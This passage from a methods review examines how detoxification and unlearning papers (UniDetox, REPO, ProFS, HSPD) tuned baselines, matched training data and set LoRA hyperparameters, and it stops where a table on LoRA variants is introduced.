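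*Learning What to Forget* (2026), a paper on unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge), has a practical way to set search ranges. It first searches the same range of learning rates for every method, from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. It then searches again for each method, from a fifth of that method's best rate to five times it. Methods that need very different rates thus get equally wide ranges around different values. On a second benchmark, the first stage had used a fixed learning rate, so the ranges came from preliminary runs and again depended on the researchers' judgment.

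One study can need both rules. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) mostly uses the same learning rate for all methods on a given dataset. It halves the rate after each unlearning task because most baselines otherwise removed too much. But for the experiments that compare methods at the same level of unlearning, it tunes each method's learning rate until the method reaches that level, because a shared rate would have left the methods at different levels.

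### UniDetox

In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tuned their own method once but tuned their main baselines separately for every model. UniDetox begins by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on hate speech. It then samples text to which the original model gives a higher probability than the hateful copy does, and fine-tunes other models on 640 of these samples. Its claimed advantage is that the same text and settings work on any model, so Lu and colleagues chose the settings on GPT-2 XL alone. For each of two learning rates, they tried between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and kept the number that gave the least toxicity, which was 3,000 steps at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 5,000 at $10^{-5}$. They then used both configurations unchanged on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

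The three main baselines each have one strength setting. They are DExperts (in a version with only the toxic auxiliary model), LM-Steer, which shifts the model's word vectors, and Task Arithmetic, which measures how toxic training changes the weights and subtracts a multiple of that change. Lu and colleagues tried 20 strengths of each baseline on every model, but they didn't tune UniDetox on the three larger models. Tuning usually favors the new method. Here it favored the baselines, which makes UniDetox's good results on those models more convincing.

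Each model needed its own search because copying a strength from one model to another could have given the baselines much higher perplexity. Task Arithmetic with a strength of 0.14 gave a perplexity of 25.8 on OPT-6.7B and 275.5 on Falcon-7B. DExperts with a strength of 1.8 gave 25.9 on OPT-6.7B and 69.3 on GPT-2 XL.

The rule for choosing each method's final setting was less even. Lu and colleagues chose UniDetox's number of steps by toxicity alone. For the baselines, they chose the strength with the lowest toxicity among those whose perplexity was no more than 10% above the higher of UniDetox's two perplexity scores on that model. The table shows this perplexity limit and DExperts' results under it. Toxicity here is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, on prompts about groups that the toxic training data left out.

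| Model | Perplexity limit | DExperts perplexity | DExperts toxicity | UniDetox toxicity, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 18.2 | 28.2 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 34.8 | 28.7 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

On Falcon-7B, UniDetox at its lower learning rate raised perplexity from 10.7 to 31.6. This gave the baselines a loose perplexity limit, and DExperts was slightly less toxic than UniDetox, though much less fluent than UniDetox at its higher learning rate. (According to the paper's text, UniDetox detoxified best on all three models, but the table does not support this.) On LLaMA2-7B the limit was tight, DExperts reached it, and UniDetox was clearly less toxic. Differences between the models may explain some of this reversal, but the limit must explain part of it, because increasing DExperts' strength lowers both toxicity and fluency.

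The OPT-6.7B row does not fit the stated rule, since DExperts and Task Arithmetic are both far above the perplexity limit, with Task Arithmetic at 25.9. The discrepancy probably helped the baselines on toxicity, and UniDetox still had by far the lowest toxicity score, so it doesn't undermine that result. But it means that nobody could reproduce the baseline settings from the description alone.

On GPT-2 XL, the search picked a strength of 0.1 for DExperts, the lowest value in its range, and DExperts barely reduced toxicity. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the range may be wrong. The next value tested was 0.2, and a strength between the two might have done better without exceeding the limit.

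Counting trials also hides large differences in running time. One 10,000-step run of UniDetox took about 50 minutes and passed through every step count in the range, so it could count as one trial or as ten. Trying a new strength for DExperts only requires generating new text, but training the toxic copies of all four models took 23.5 hours. Teja S and colleagues counted trials because their estimator needs independent draws, and their conclusions held when they counted time instead. That check is worth repeating whenever methods differ this much.

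### REPO

The REPO paper by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, from February 2026, is harder to judge. It compares REPO with four baselines: DPO, NPO, RMU and Circuit Breakers. The last two, like REPO, act on hidden states. RMU pushes those of toxic text toward a random vector, and Circuit Breakers pushes them away from harmful directions. The researchers ran all methods for the same number of epochs (ten on GPT-2 and five on Gemma-2B, an open-weight Google model) and did not check whether each had finished improving. The learning rates differed. The toxicity scores in the table are for prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs.

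| Method | Learning rate, GPT-2 medium | Toxicity, GPT-2 medium | Learning rate, Gemma-2B | Toxicity, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 0.281 | – | 0.208 |
| REPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.116 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.083 |
| DPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.144 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.146 |
| NPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.143 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.247 |
| RMU | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.215 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.206 |
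| Circuit Breakers | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.120 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.160 |

REPO has a higher learning rate than DPO and NPO on every model. Its rate is twice theirs on GPT-2 small and five times theirs on GPT-2 medium. On Gemma-2B, it is five times DPO's and ten times NPO's. Different rates can be fair. To judge whether these are, readers would need to know which values Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried for each method and how they chose among them, but the paper describes no search grid.

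NPO's result on Gemma-2B shows why the choice between equal hyperparameter values and equal tuning effort matters. NPO halved toxicity on GPT-2 medium, tying with DPO, but left Gemma-2B at 0.247, more toxic than before detoxification training. RMU also failed to reduce Gemma-2B's toxicity, leaving it at 0.206.

One explanation is that NPO suits Gemma-2B badly. It lowers the probability of particular toxic texts, and some of the freed probability can go to other toxic texts. The other is that the run had poor settings, most likely too low a learning rate. Too high a rate seems less likely, because the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 0.42. On the separate challenge prompts, toxicity fell only from 0.486 to 0.439, so NPO seems to have changed the model's behavior very little. Too low a learning rate would have this effect, but so would a weak method, and readers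 can't tell which is responsible from one published configuration.

Evidence from outside the paper gives some reason to suspect the learning rate. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained all the weights of the GPT-2 models but used LoRA for Gemma-2B, and LoRA often needs a higher rate. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearning study, used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for NPO when training all the weights and $10^{-4}$ for its LoRA runs. In the REPO comparison, NPO's rate on Gemma-2B was also $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a twentieth of that LoRA rate. The models and data were different, so this is only a hint.

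Li, Liu and colleagues report a similarly odd result. Circuit Breakers scored 40.3% and 44.0% on two safety benchmarks where plain fine-tuning scores 50% by definition. They argue that a repair after harmful fine-tuning comes too late, which would explain a score near 50% but hardly one 10 points lower. A poor choice of layers is an obvious alternative explanation, since they also note that Circuit Breakers depends heavily on that choice.

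Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues defend their use of DPO and NPO by citing standard settings and matched performance. They extend this defense to RMU and Circuit Breakers, which they say they reproduced faithfully. This offers some protection against coding errors, but it is much weaker evidence that the settings suit Gemma-2B, because an implementation can match published results on the original task and still have a poor learning rate for a new model and new data.

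The published values also seem inconsistent with calling the settings "standard". DPO's $\beta$ is 0.5 on both GPT-2 models and 0.2 on Gemma-2B. NPO's weight on the toxic text is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the three models. A single set of defaults can't produce three different weights, so somebody must have adjusted them. The caption of the settings table mentions configuration files that list several values for a parameter, which is a common way to set up a search, and gives two NPO runs on Gemma-2B as an example. The baselines may therefore have had more tuning than the defense implies, but we can't tell how much.

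Other researchers also disagree on NPO's default $\beta$. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) uses 0.9 and describes it as the original paper's default, while the REPO comparison uses 0.5. By the formula above, once the log-probability of a toxic text has fallen by 10, the push on it falls to 1.3% of its initial strength with a $\beta$ of 0.5, and to 0.02% with 0.9. Training continues to act on the same texts for longer with the smaller value, so the choice of default could easily affect the result.

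The remaining difference in treatment looks minor. For numerical stability, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues gave only DPO and NPO gradient clipping and a cap on extreme values inside the loss. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, here 10. These additions probably helped the two methods or had no effect, unless the gradients were over the limit most of the time.

Some of REPO's settings are also unclear. In the pseudocode, $\alpha$ is the weight on the term that keeps the model close to the original, but in the list of definitions it is the weight on the term that erases the difference between toxic and nontoxic text. With $\alpha = 0.2$, as on both GPT-2 models, the erasing term gets 80% of the weight under the pseudocode and 20% under the definitions. On Gemma-2B, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the weights are the same either way. The discriminator has a separate learning rate,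 which is missing from the settings table. REPO therefore has at least three settings to tune, compared with two for DPO.

The margins over the best baselines are small enough for all this to matter. On GPT-2 small, REPO's toxicity on the challenge prompts is 0.21 in the main text, compared with 0.24 for NPO, but 0.19 in the ablation tables. REPO's perplexity is also 23.6 in the text and 28.2 in the tables, so the results probably come from different runs or a different way of scoring. Either way, REPO's two toxicity scores differ by 0.02, almost as much as the 0.03 gap between REPO and NPO.

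The learning rate may also matter for the paper's central claim that REPO is harder to undo. After a short round of retraining on toxic examples, GPT-2 medium's toxicity on the challenge prompts rose from 0.206 to 0.294 with REPO and from 0.224 to 0.357 with DPO. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO changes the weights much more than DPO or NPO does, and they cite earlier work that linked larger changes to greater resistance to this kind of attack. They attribute the larger changes to REPO's design and say that structural differences, "not hyperparameter sweeps", account for its robustness. But REPO also trained at five times DPO's learning rate on this model, and a higher rate tends to move the weights further under any loss. The evidence that REPO concentrates its changes on the toxic tokens supports their explanation, since a higher learning rate wouldn't obviously do that.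 However, that evidence doesn't show how much of REPO's advantage in robustness would remain if DPO's weights had moved as far.

A few extra runs would answer most of these questions. Training Gemma-2B with NPO at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ would show whether NPO's toxicity score of 0.247 is due to the method or its settings. If toxicity fell to around DPO's 0.146, the published run was poorly tuned. If it stayed near 0.2 at every rate, there would be much stronger evidence that NPO is weak on this model. Training GPT-2 medium with DPO at REPO's learning rate would test the robustness claim in the same way.

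The February version states that the full training and evaluation code will be released once a conference accepts the paper. The paper is now on the 2026 website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *REPO: Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization*. The abstract there repeats the claim of state-of-the-art robustness but contains no training details. The code would help most if it included the configuration files, which could show how many hyperparameter values were tried for each method.

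## What does it mean to train two methods on the same data?

Two methods can share a dataset and still learn from very different material. Researchers may give them different numbers of examples or split the examples differently between training and validation. The methods may also use different parts of each example, and some need text or labels from a second dataset.

Each row of preference data contains a nontoxic and a toxic continuation. DPO trains on both. Fine-tuning on clean text uses only the nontoxic one, so it trains on half as many continuations from the same number of rows. NPO's main loss uses only the toxic one. Whether the clean-text method should get extra text to make up for this depends on the purpose of the comparison. To learn how well each method uses a fixed set of pairs, researchers should give every method those pairs and nothing else. To learn which method to deploy,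 they should give the clean-text method as much clean text as a real user could easily collect, because clean text is easier to get than matched pairs.

Decoding methods often use a second dataset. When Uppaal and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 medium, DExperts had the lowest toxicity, 13.87%, but its two auxiliary models need their own training text, so we can't tell from these results how much of its lead comes from that text. Toxification Reversal, which steers the model using how it responds to a positive and a negative prompt, needed no training data and reached 27.94% toxicity, close to ProFS.

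Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 25,150 hate-speech examples for UniDetox and for every baseline that needs toxic training text. But they left out the clean auxiliary model that DExperts normally uses, so they compared UniDetox with a reduced version of DExperts.

### The paired toxicity dataset

Much of the work on GPT-2 relies on the 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues made. The prompts are Wikipedia sentences from the WikiText-2 collection. They generated the rejected texts with PPLM, a technique that attaches a small classifier to the model and shifts the model's activations at each step in the direction the classifier associates with toxicity.

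The classifier was a linear probe, a single vector that separates toxic from nontoxic hidden states. Lee and colleagues trained it on a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 labeled comments, and it was 94% accurate on held-out comments. Because the probe helped to make the pairs, they carry information from this much larger dataset. In one of the paper's own comparisons, subtracting the probe vector from GPT-2's last layer lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208 at about the same perplexity. The subtraction used only the Jigsaw comments, while DPO used the pairs and, through the probe, the comments as well. The extra data could explain DPO's small lead.

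The preferred text in each pair is what GPT-2 would most likely have written anyway, so fine-tuning GPT-2 on the preferred text alone would teach it little. A clean-text baseline trained this way would probably look weak. It would do better with carefully filtered web documents, which this method usually uses. Training every method on the same pairs would therefore put the clean-text baseline at a disadvantage.

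The pairs also mean something different when they are used to train another model. Uppaal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J on them, and for these models the preferred text is the output of a much smaller model. Lee and colleagues added Llama 2 in a later version of their paper, again with pairs built using PPLM.

The rejected text is not always toxic. In two of the four sample pairs that Uppaal and colleagues print, it is harmless, including one about netball associations pulling out of a tournament. Uppaal and colleagues also describe the nontoxic halves as extracts from WikiText-2, but one sample mentions "President Trump's son", and WikiText-2 dates from 2016, before Trump took office. GPT-2 must have written that continuation, as Lee and colleagues describe.

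### Overlap between training and test text

Lee and colleagues took their prompts from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on the same dataset, but did not name the split they used for either. If they used the same sentences for both, perplexity could understate the damage to the model.

The overlap is probably small or absent. WikiText-2's development and test splits together contain about 460,000 words, or perhaps 20,000 sentences, which is too few for 24,576 different prompts. Most or all of the prompts probably came from the much larger training split. Uppaal and colleagues measured perplexity on the development split, so their results are probably unaffected too. Lee and colleagues released the pairs, so anyone could check by searching them for sentences from the test text.

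Even a real overlap would matter little for DPO, because its loss covers only the continuations, not the Wikipedia sentence in the prompt. Clean-text fine-tuning often includes the prompt in its loss, in which case an overlap would make the fine-tuned model look more fluent than it should.

A bigger concern is that the training prompts and the perplexity test both come from Wikipedia, so the test measures damage on the kind of text that training was most likely to protect. A method could make the model much worse at dialogue or fiction without changing this score. Measuring perplexity on a second kind of text would be an easy fix.

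The toxicity prompts come from the web, so they are unlikely to overlap with the Wikipedia sentences. In a caption in the ProFS paper, Uppaal and colleagues write that they found ProFS's toxic directions in 500 samples from RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the challenge prompts. But they describe the experiments as using Lee and colleagues' pairs, so the caption may be a mistake or refer to a separate analysis. If the edit itself had used the test prompts, ProFS's scores would be inflated.

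Testing on familiar prompts does not seem to have made much difference in the REPO paper. On GPT-2 medium, REPO reduced toxicity by 59% on prompts from the paired dataset and by 60% on the challenge prompts. DPO reduced it by 49% and 56%, respectively.

The training data and the toxicity scorer can also depend on the same labels. Uppaal and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets, as was the probe used to create the training pairs. This doesn't favor ProFS over DPO, since both use the pairs, but it could favor either of them over a method whose toxicity data came from another source.

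### ProFS and DPO with equal numbers of pairs

ProFS calculates its edit directly from the pairs. For each edited layer, let $X^{\text{tox}}$ and $X^{\text{non}}$ hold the hidden states of the toxic and nontoxic sentences, with one row per sentence. Let $\mu$ be the average nontoxic row, which mostly encodes punctuation and common words. The difference matrix, without the part along $\mu$, is

$$T = \left(X^{\text{tox}} - X^{\text{non}}\right)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

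A singular value decomposition of $T$ gives the directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, starting with the one along which the pairs differ most. ProFS removes the first $k$ from $W$, the matrix that writes the output of the layer's feed-forward block:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\right) W$$

After this edit, the block can no longer add anything along those directions. On GPT-2 medium, $k$ is 2 and the edit covers the top 10 of the 24 layers. Uppaal and colleagues found that the vocabulary closest to the two directions was mostly swear words and insults.

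In the main results, ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. The appendix compares them on GPT-2 medium with equal numbers of pairs. Each score is the average of three runs on different random samples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Pairs | DPO toxicity | ProFS toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.00% | 48.00% |
| 5 | 47.85% (4.15) | 40.68% (4.07) |
| 10 | 47.72% (4.09) | 42.57% (6.82) |
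| 50 | 47.38% (3.25) | 30.64% (3.48) |
| 100 | 46.12% (2.68) | 28.62% (3.33) |
| 500 | 37.61% (1.03) | 26.83% (0.89) |
| 1,000 | 37.61% (0.54) | 26.62% (0.66) |

ProFS needs less data than DPO at these settings. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity by 17 points, while DPO reduced it by less than one. ProFS with 50 pairs also left less toxicity than DPO with 2,000, which reached 36.36%. ProFS raised perplexity modestly.

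Uppaal and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified one-layer model. Each pair contributes some toxic signal and some noise to DPO's first gradient, and DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out. ProFS needs fewer pairs because its decomposition extracts the directions they share. As a check, they measured how much of GPT-2's real first-step gradient lies in the directions ProFS removes, and this share grew as they added pairs. The argument fits the results but covers only the first step of a DPO run, and the gradient changes as the model learns.

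For DPO, a small dataset can also mean a short run. With 50 pairs and the default batch size of 4, one pass takes 13 updates, each at a learning rate of one millionth. Perplexity rose only from 29.70 to 29.75, which suggests that the model had hardly changed. Some of DPO's apparent need for data may therefore be a need for more updates. Running DPO for the same number of updates at every dataset size would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates, though many passes over 50 pairs could lead the model to memorize them. ProFS does not have this problem because it uses the pairs in a single calculation.

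Training both methods on the same number of pairs also doesn't show the best that each can reach. DPO's toxicity was 37.61% at both 500 and 1,000 pairs and 36.36% at 2,000, so more data of the same kind may not help much. This apparent plateau could come from the learning rate or the early-stopping rule as easily as from DPO itself. ProFS also levels off, at a point that depends on its settings. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 10 to 20 instead of the top ten, toxicity fell only to 32.04%.

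The count of training pairs leaves out the data used to choose those settings. Uppaal and colleagues first estimated $k$ from 50 pairs, then refined it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. The ProFS run with five pairs benefited from a $k$ they had chosen using more than five. DPO also needs extra pairs to decide when to stop training. Someone with only five pairs could not have tuned either method this way, so a claim about data efficiency should include the validation pairs.

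There is some evidence that the advantage extends beyond toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B with 500 examples of general preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the ProFS model's answers to the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Uppaal and colleagues give no margin of error for that gap.

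### Wrong labels

Uppaal and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the toxic and nontoxic texts in a share of 500 pairs.

| Pairs with swapped labels | DPO toxicity | ProFS toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61% | 26.83% |
| 10% | 42.08% | 26.50% |
| 30% | 45.84% | 26.81% |
| 50% | 51.40% | 28.15% |

ProFS barely changed because the directions it finds depend only on the sum of the products $t_i t_i^\top$, where $t_i$ is a pair's row in the difference matrix. Swapping the pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, which leaves the product the same. ProFS therefore finds the line along which the two texts differ, without identifying which end is toxic. The labels still affect it through $\mu$, the average of the supposedly nontoxic sentences. This effect is small because toxic and nontoxic sentences have almost the same average direction, as Uppaal and colleagues found.

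Swapping labels tests for only one kind of error. ProFS relies on toxicity being the main difference between the two texts in each pair. If the toxic texts in some dataset were also consistently more informal, ProFS might remove informality as well, and swapping labels would not reveal this. Swapping also doesn't imitate the error in Lee and colleagues' dataset, where some of the rejected text is harmless.

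With half the labels swapped, the pairs favor neither toxic nor non-toxic text on average, so DPO should leave toxicity near the original 48%. Toxicity instead rose to 51.40%, with a standard deviation of only 0.56, and the paper does not explain why.

For DExperts, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the clean and toxic auxiliary models, and toxicity rose to 88%. They list this beside ProFS's 28.15% as evidence of robustness, but swapping the models is equivalent to flipping every label, whereas ProFS was tested with half its labels wrong. A matched test would train both auxiliary models on text with half the labels swapped. The models would then be nearly identical, their effects would cancel, and toxicity would probably stay close to the original model's.

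### When the data is the method

Some methods change only the training text. One is HSPD, a corpus-rewriting method that Shao and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2026. Its closest competitor is UniDetox, which also fine-tunes on generated text. Giving both methods the same training text would remove the difference the comparison is meant to measure. Researchers can instead use the same raw source, number of tokens and fine-tuning recipe for both.

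Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, to rewrite hate speech, and a smaller Qwen model as the toxic model beside it. At every token, HSPD lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favors most, by more when the two models' predictions differ more. It samples 18 rewrites of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness, and keeps the one with the highest score on

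$$\lambda\,(1 - \text{toxicity}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity}$$

Detoxify measures the toxicity, an embedding model measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The table gives the probability of toxic output. The first number in each cell is for prompts about groups that the hate-speech training data covered, and the second is for prompts about people with disabilities, whom the data did not cover.

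| Model | Unchanged | UniDetox | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.15 |

Both methods started from the same raw data, including the same four categories of hate speech. But UniDetox uses the hate speech only to train a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, and its final text reads like ordinary news and sports writing. HSPD's text is still about the targeted groups, and so are the test prompts. This probably helps HSPD, whose lead over UniDetox averages 0.16 on the groups the data covers and 0.06 on the group it leaves out. With OPT-6.7B, UniDetox is slightly ahead on the left-out group. HSPD also draws on what the newer Qwen models learned in their own training.

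Each method fine-tuned on 640 texts, but probably not on the same number of tokens. The rewritten texts in HSPD's corpus average about 36 words or tokens (presumably one of the two), or roughly 23,000 for 640 texts. UniDetox's texts can be up to 256 tokens long, for a total of up to about 164,000. HSPD may therefore have achieved its results with a seventh of the text. Short training texts may also teach a model to write less. After HSPD, the share of GPT2-XL's continuations with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, rose from 4.6% to 9.1% on the covered groups. An empty continuation can't be toxic, but this increase is too small to explain much of HSPD's lead.

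The training settings also differed. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned on HSPD's text with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, but don't say how many passes they made over it. For UniDetox, they used Lu and colleagues' published text and settings, except that they changed the batch size from 8 to 16. Their UniDetox scores on the three larger models are within 0.02 of those Lu and colleagues reported for their higher learning rate, so the rerun seems faithful. They list a filtering setting of 1 where Lu and colleagues used 0.1. This is presumably a typo, because at 1 the filter would leave only the most likely token at each step, and all 640 texts would be identical.

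A control experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that the training recipe can matter as much as the training text. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL, with no detoxification step, at the lower of UniDetox's two learning rates. The table gives Detoxify results for the group left out of the toxic training data.

| Model | Unchanged | Ordinary GPT-2 text, $10^{-5}$ | UniDetox text, $10^{-5}$ | UniDetox text, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
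|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

At the lower learning rate, fine-tuning on UniDetox's text reduced toxicity by only 0.01 to 0.03 more than fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text. The gap was 0.04 to 0.13 when Perspective scored the outputs, so UniDetox's text probably does have a real effect. But the large reductions appeared at the higher rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, for which Lu and colleagues report no control. Ordinary text might have done nearly as well there. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from UniDetox's text and how much from heavier fine-tuning on almost any mild text.

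In a different control, Shao and colleagues had Qwen rewrite the hate speech using only a prompt. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on these simple rewrites reduced toxicity only to 0.48 on the covered groups. Adding the toxic model reduced it to 0.26, which is good evidence that this step matters for GPT2-XL. On the larger models, the simple rewrites alone reduced toxicity to 0.25 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.19 for OPT-6.7B and 0.18 for Falcon-7B, all below UniDetox. On LLaMA2-7B, an older and simpler way of using the toxic model did slightly better than HSPD, at 0.15 and 0.16, although Shao and colleagues describe the older method as inferior.

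This comparison also uses Detoxify both to help choose HSPD's training texts and to score the finished models. UniDetox doesn't use it to choose texts. A rewritten text can get a low toxicity score from a classifier and still be hateful. One published example replaces an antisemitic slur with a neutral word but keeps the claim that Jews have taken control. Scoring the models with a second classifier, as Lu and colleagues did, would show whether HSPD's lead depends on toxicity that Detoxify misses.

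A fairer comparison would give both methods the same hate speech, have each produce its own training text, and trim both texts to the same number of tokens. Because both methods use the same loss, they can reasonably share one fine-tuning recipe, ideally repeated at two or three learning rates. The comparison should also apply this recipe to ordinary GPT-2 text and simple rewrites, at every learning rate, to show how much training on any mild text would reduce toxicity.

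## Which LoRA settings have to match?

Training with LoRA requires choosing a rank, an alpha, which layers to adapt, a dropout rate, an initialization and a learning rate. Rank and layers determine which changes LoRA can make to the model, while alpha, initialization and learning rate mostly determine how fast training makes them. A comparison of two detoxification losses on one model should therefore use the same rank and layers for both, but tune the learning rate separately for each. Alpha and initialization can also be the same, provided the learning-rate search is wide enough to compensate for a poor choice.

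### Rank and alpha

A typical weight matrix in a model with about 7 billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, LoRA trains 524,288 numbers for that matrix (262,144 each in $B$ and $A$), equal to 3.1% of its size. At rank 8, it trains 65,536, or 0.4%. The rank also limits the kind of change LoRA can make, because the product $BA$ can alter the layer's output along at most $r$ directions.

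The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ also varies between papers. It was 0.25 in ProFS's DPO baseline for the larger models, but $\alpha$ is commonly set to twice the rank, which makes the factor 2. Two papers can therefore both report LoRA with a rank of 64 while one multiplies $BA$ by a factor eight times as large as the other's.

A higher learning rate can largely make up for a smaller $\alpha$. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from an AI company, works out the trade-off for Adam, which moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large the gradient is. With the usual starting point of a random $A$ and a zero $B$, two quantities determine how training goes:

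$$\alpha \, s_A \, \eta_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s_A}{\eta_A}$$

Here $s_A$ is the typical size of the entries in $A$ at the start, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the learning rates of the two matrices. The first quantity determines the size of the initial updates to the layer, and the second determines how many steps $A$ needs to move far from its starting values.

If a researcher lowers $\alpha$ from 128 to 16, raising $B$'s learning rate eightfold and leaving $A$'s unchanged keeps training the same. But $A$ and $B$ usually share one learning rate. Raising it eightfold restores the size of the first updates but also makes $A$ move away from its starting values eight times as fast. A learning-rate search therefore compensates for most, but not all, of the effect of $\alpha$.

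If $\alpha$ is fixed, the expected first change to the layer is the same at every rank, because $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. When Thinking Machines Lab kept $\alpha$ at 32, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Matching the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ doesn't match the first updates when the ranks differ. If $\alpha$ is always twice the rank, the scaling factor is always 2, but the first updates are about four times as large at rank 64 as at rank 16.

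Researchers disagree about the best convention for $\alpha$. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that favor setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank, because with a fixed $\alpha$ LoRA may use only a few of the directions that a large rank allows. Thinking Machines Lab tried to improve on its fixed $\alpha$ of 32 and couldn't. A third convention divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. With a rank of 16 and an $\alpha$ of 64, this gives a scaling factor of 16, while the usual formula gives 4. A paper therefore needs to include the formula as well as the rank and $\alpha$.

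### Layers, dropout and initialization

Researchers also choose which weight matrices receive a correction. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which help move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Hu and colleagues originally recommended LoRA for the attention matrices only, and many later papers did the same.

Thinking Machines Lab found that applying LoRA only to the attention matrices performs clearly worse than applying it to the feed-forward matrices. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 trained 0.25 billion parameters. LoRA on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128 trained 0.24 billion and reached a lower loss. Adding the attention matrices to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The pattern was similar on a second model and in reinforcement learning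 on mathematics problems. A comparison between two methods can therefore be unfair even if both train about the same number of parameters, because they may apply LoRA to different matrices.

The choice of which matrices LoRA trains matters for comparisons with ProFS, which edits only feed-forward matrices. A DPO baseline with LoRA on the attention matrices alone could not change the weights that ProFS changes. The ProFS paper describes its DPO baseline as using LoRA "on each layer", which could mean the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices or both.

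Dropout sets a random share of LoRA's inputs to zero at each training step so that the correction does not depend on only a few of them. ProFS's DPO baseline used a rate of 0.1. Dropout guards against memorization, so it probably matters most when training makes many passes over a small dataset. When two losses are compared on the same training pairs, it is reasonable to use the same rate for both, unless one leads to overfitting much sooner.

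In the usual initialization, $B$ is zero, so $A$ has no gradient at the first step and only $B$ changes. Several variants of LoRA initialize the matrices differently. PiSSA builds $A$ and $B$ from the $r$ strongest components of the weight matrix $W$, found with a singular value decomposition. It subtracts the product of the two matrices from the frozen weights, so the model still starts out identical to the original, but both matrices change from the first step. MiLoRA does the same with the weakest components. These variants can learn at very different speeds from plain LoRA at the same learning rate.

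### How learning rates changed the ranking of LoRA variants

Papers introducing LoRA variants have reported large improvements over plain LoRA. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, had a reported gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers on such variants set up their comparisons, including 54 from major conferences and journals and 10 prominent or recent preprints. In 46 of them, all results came from a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best result, so readers can't check whether the search range included each method's best setting.

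Lee, Ko and colleagues then compared plain LoRA with nine variants. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, from about $10^{-6}$ to as high as $6.3 \times 10^{-3}$. For some models and tasks, they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. They always set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which makes the scaling factor 1. The models had 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and instruction-following.

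The table shows results on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with rank 128 and batch size 64. Each accuracy is the average of three runs. Init[AB] starts both matrices at random values.

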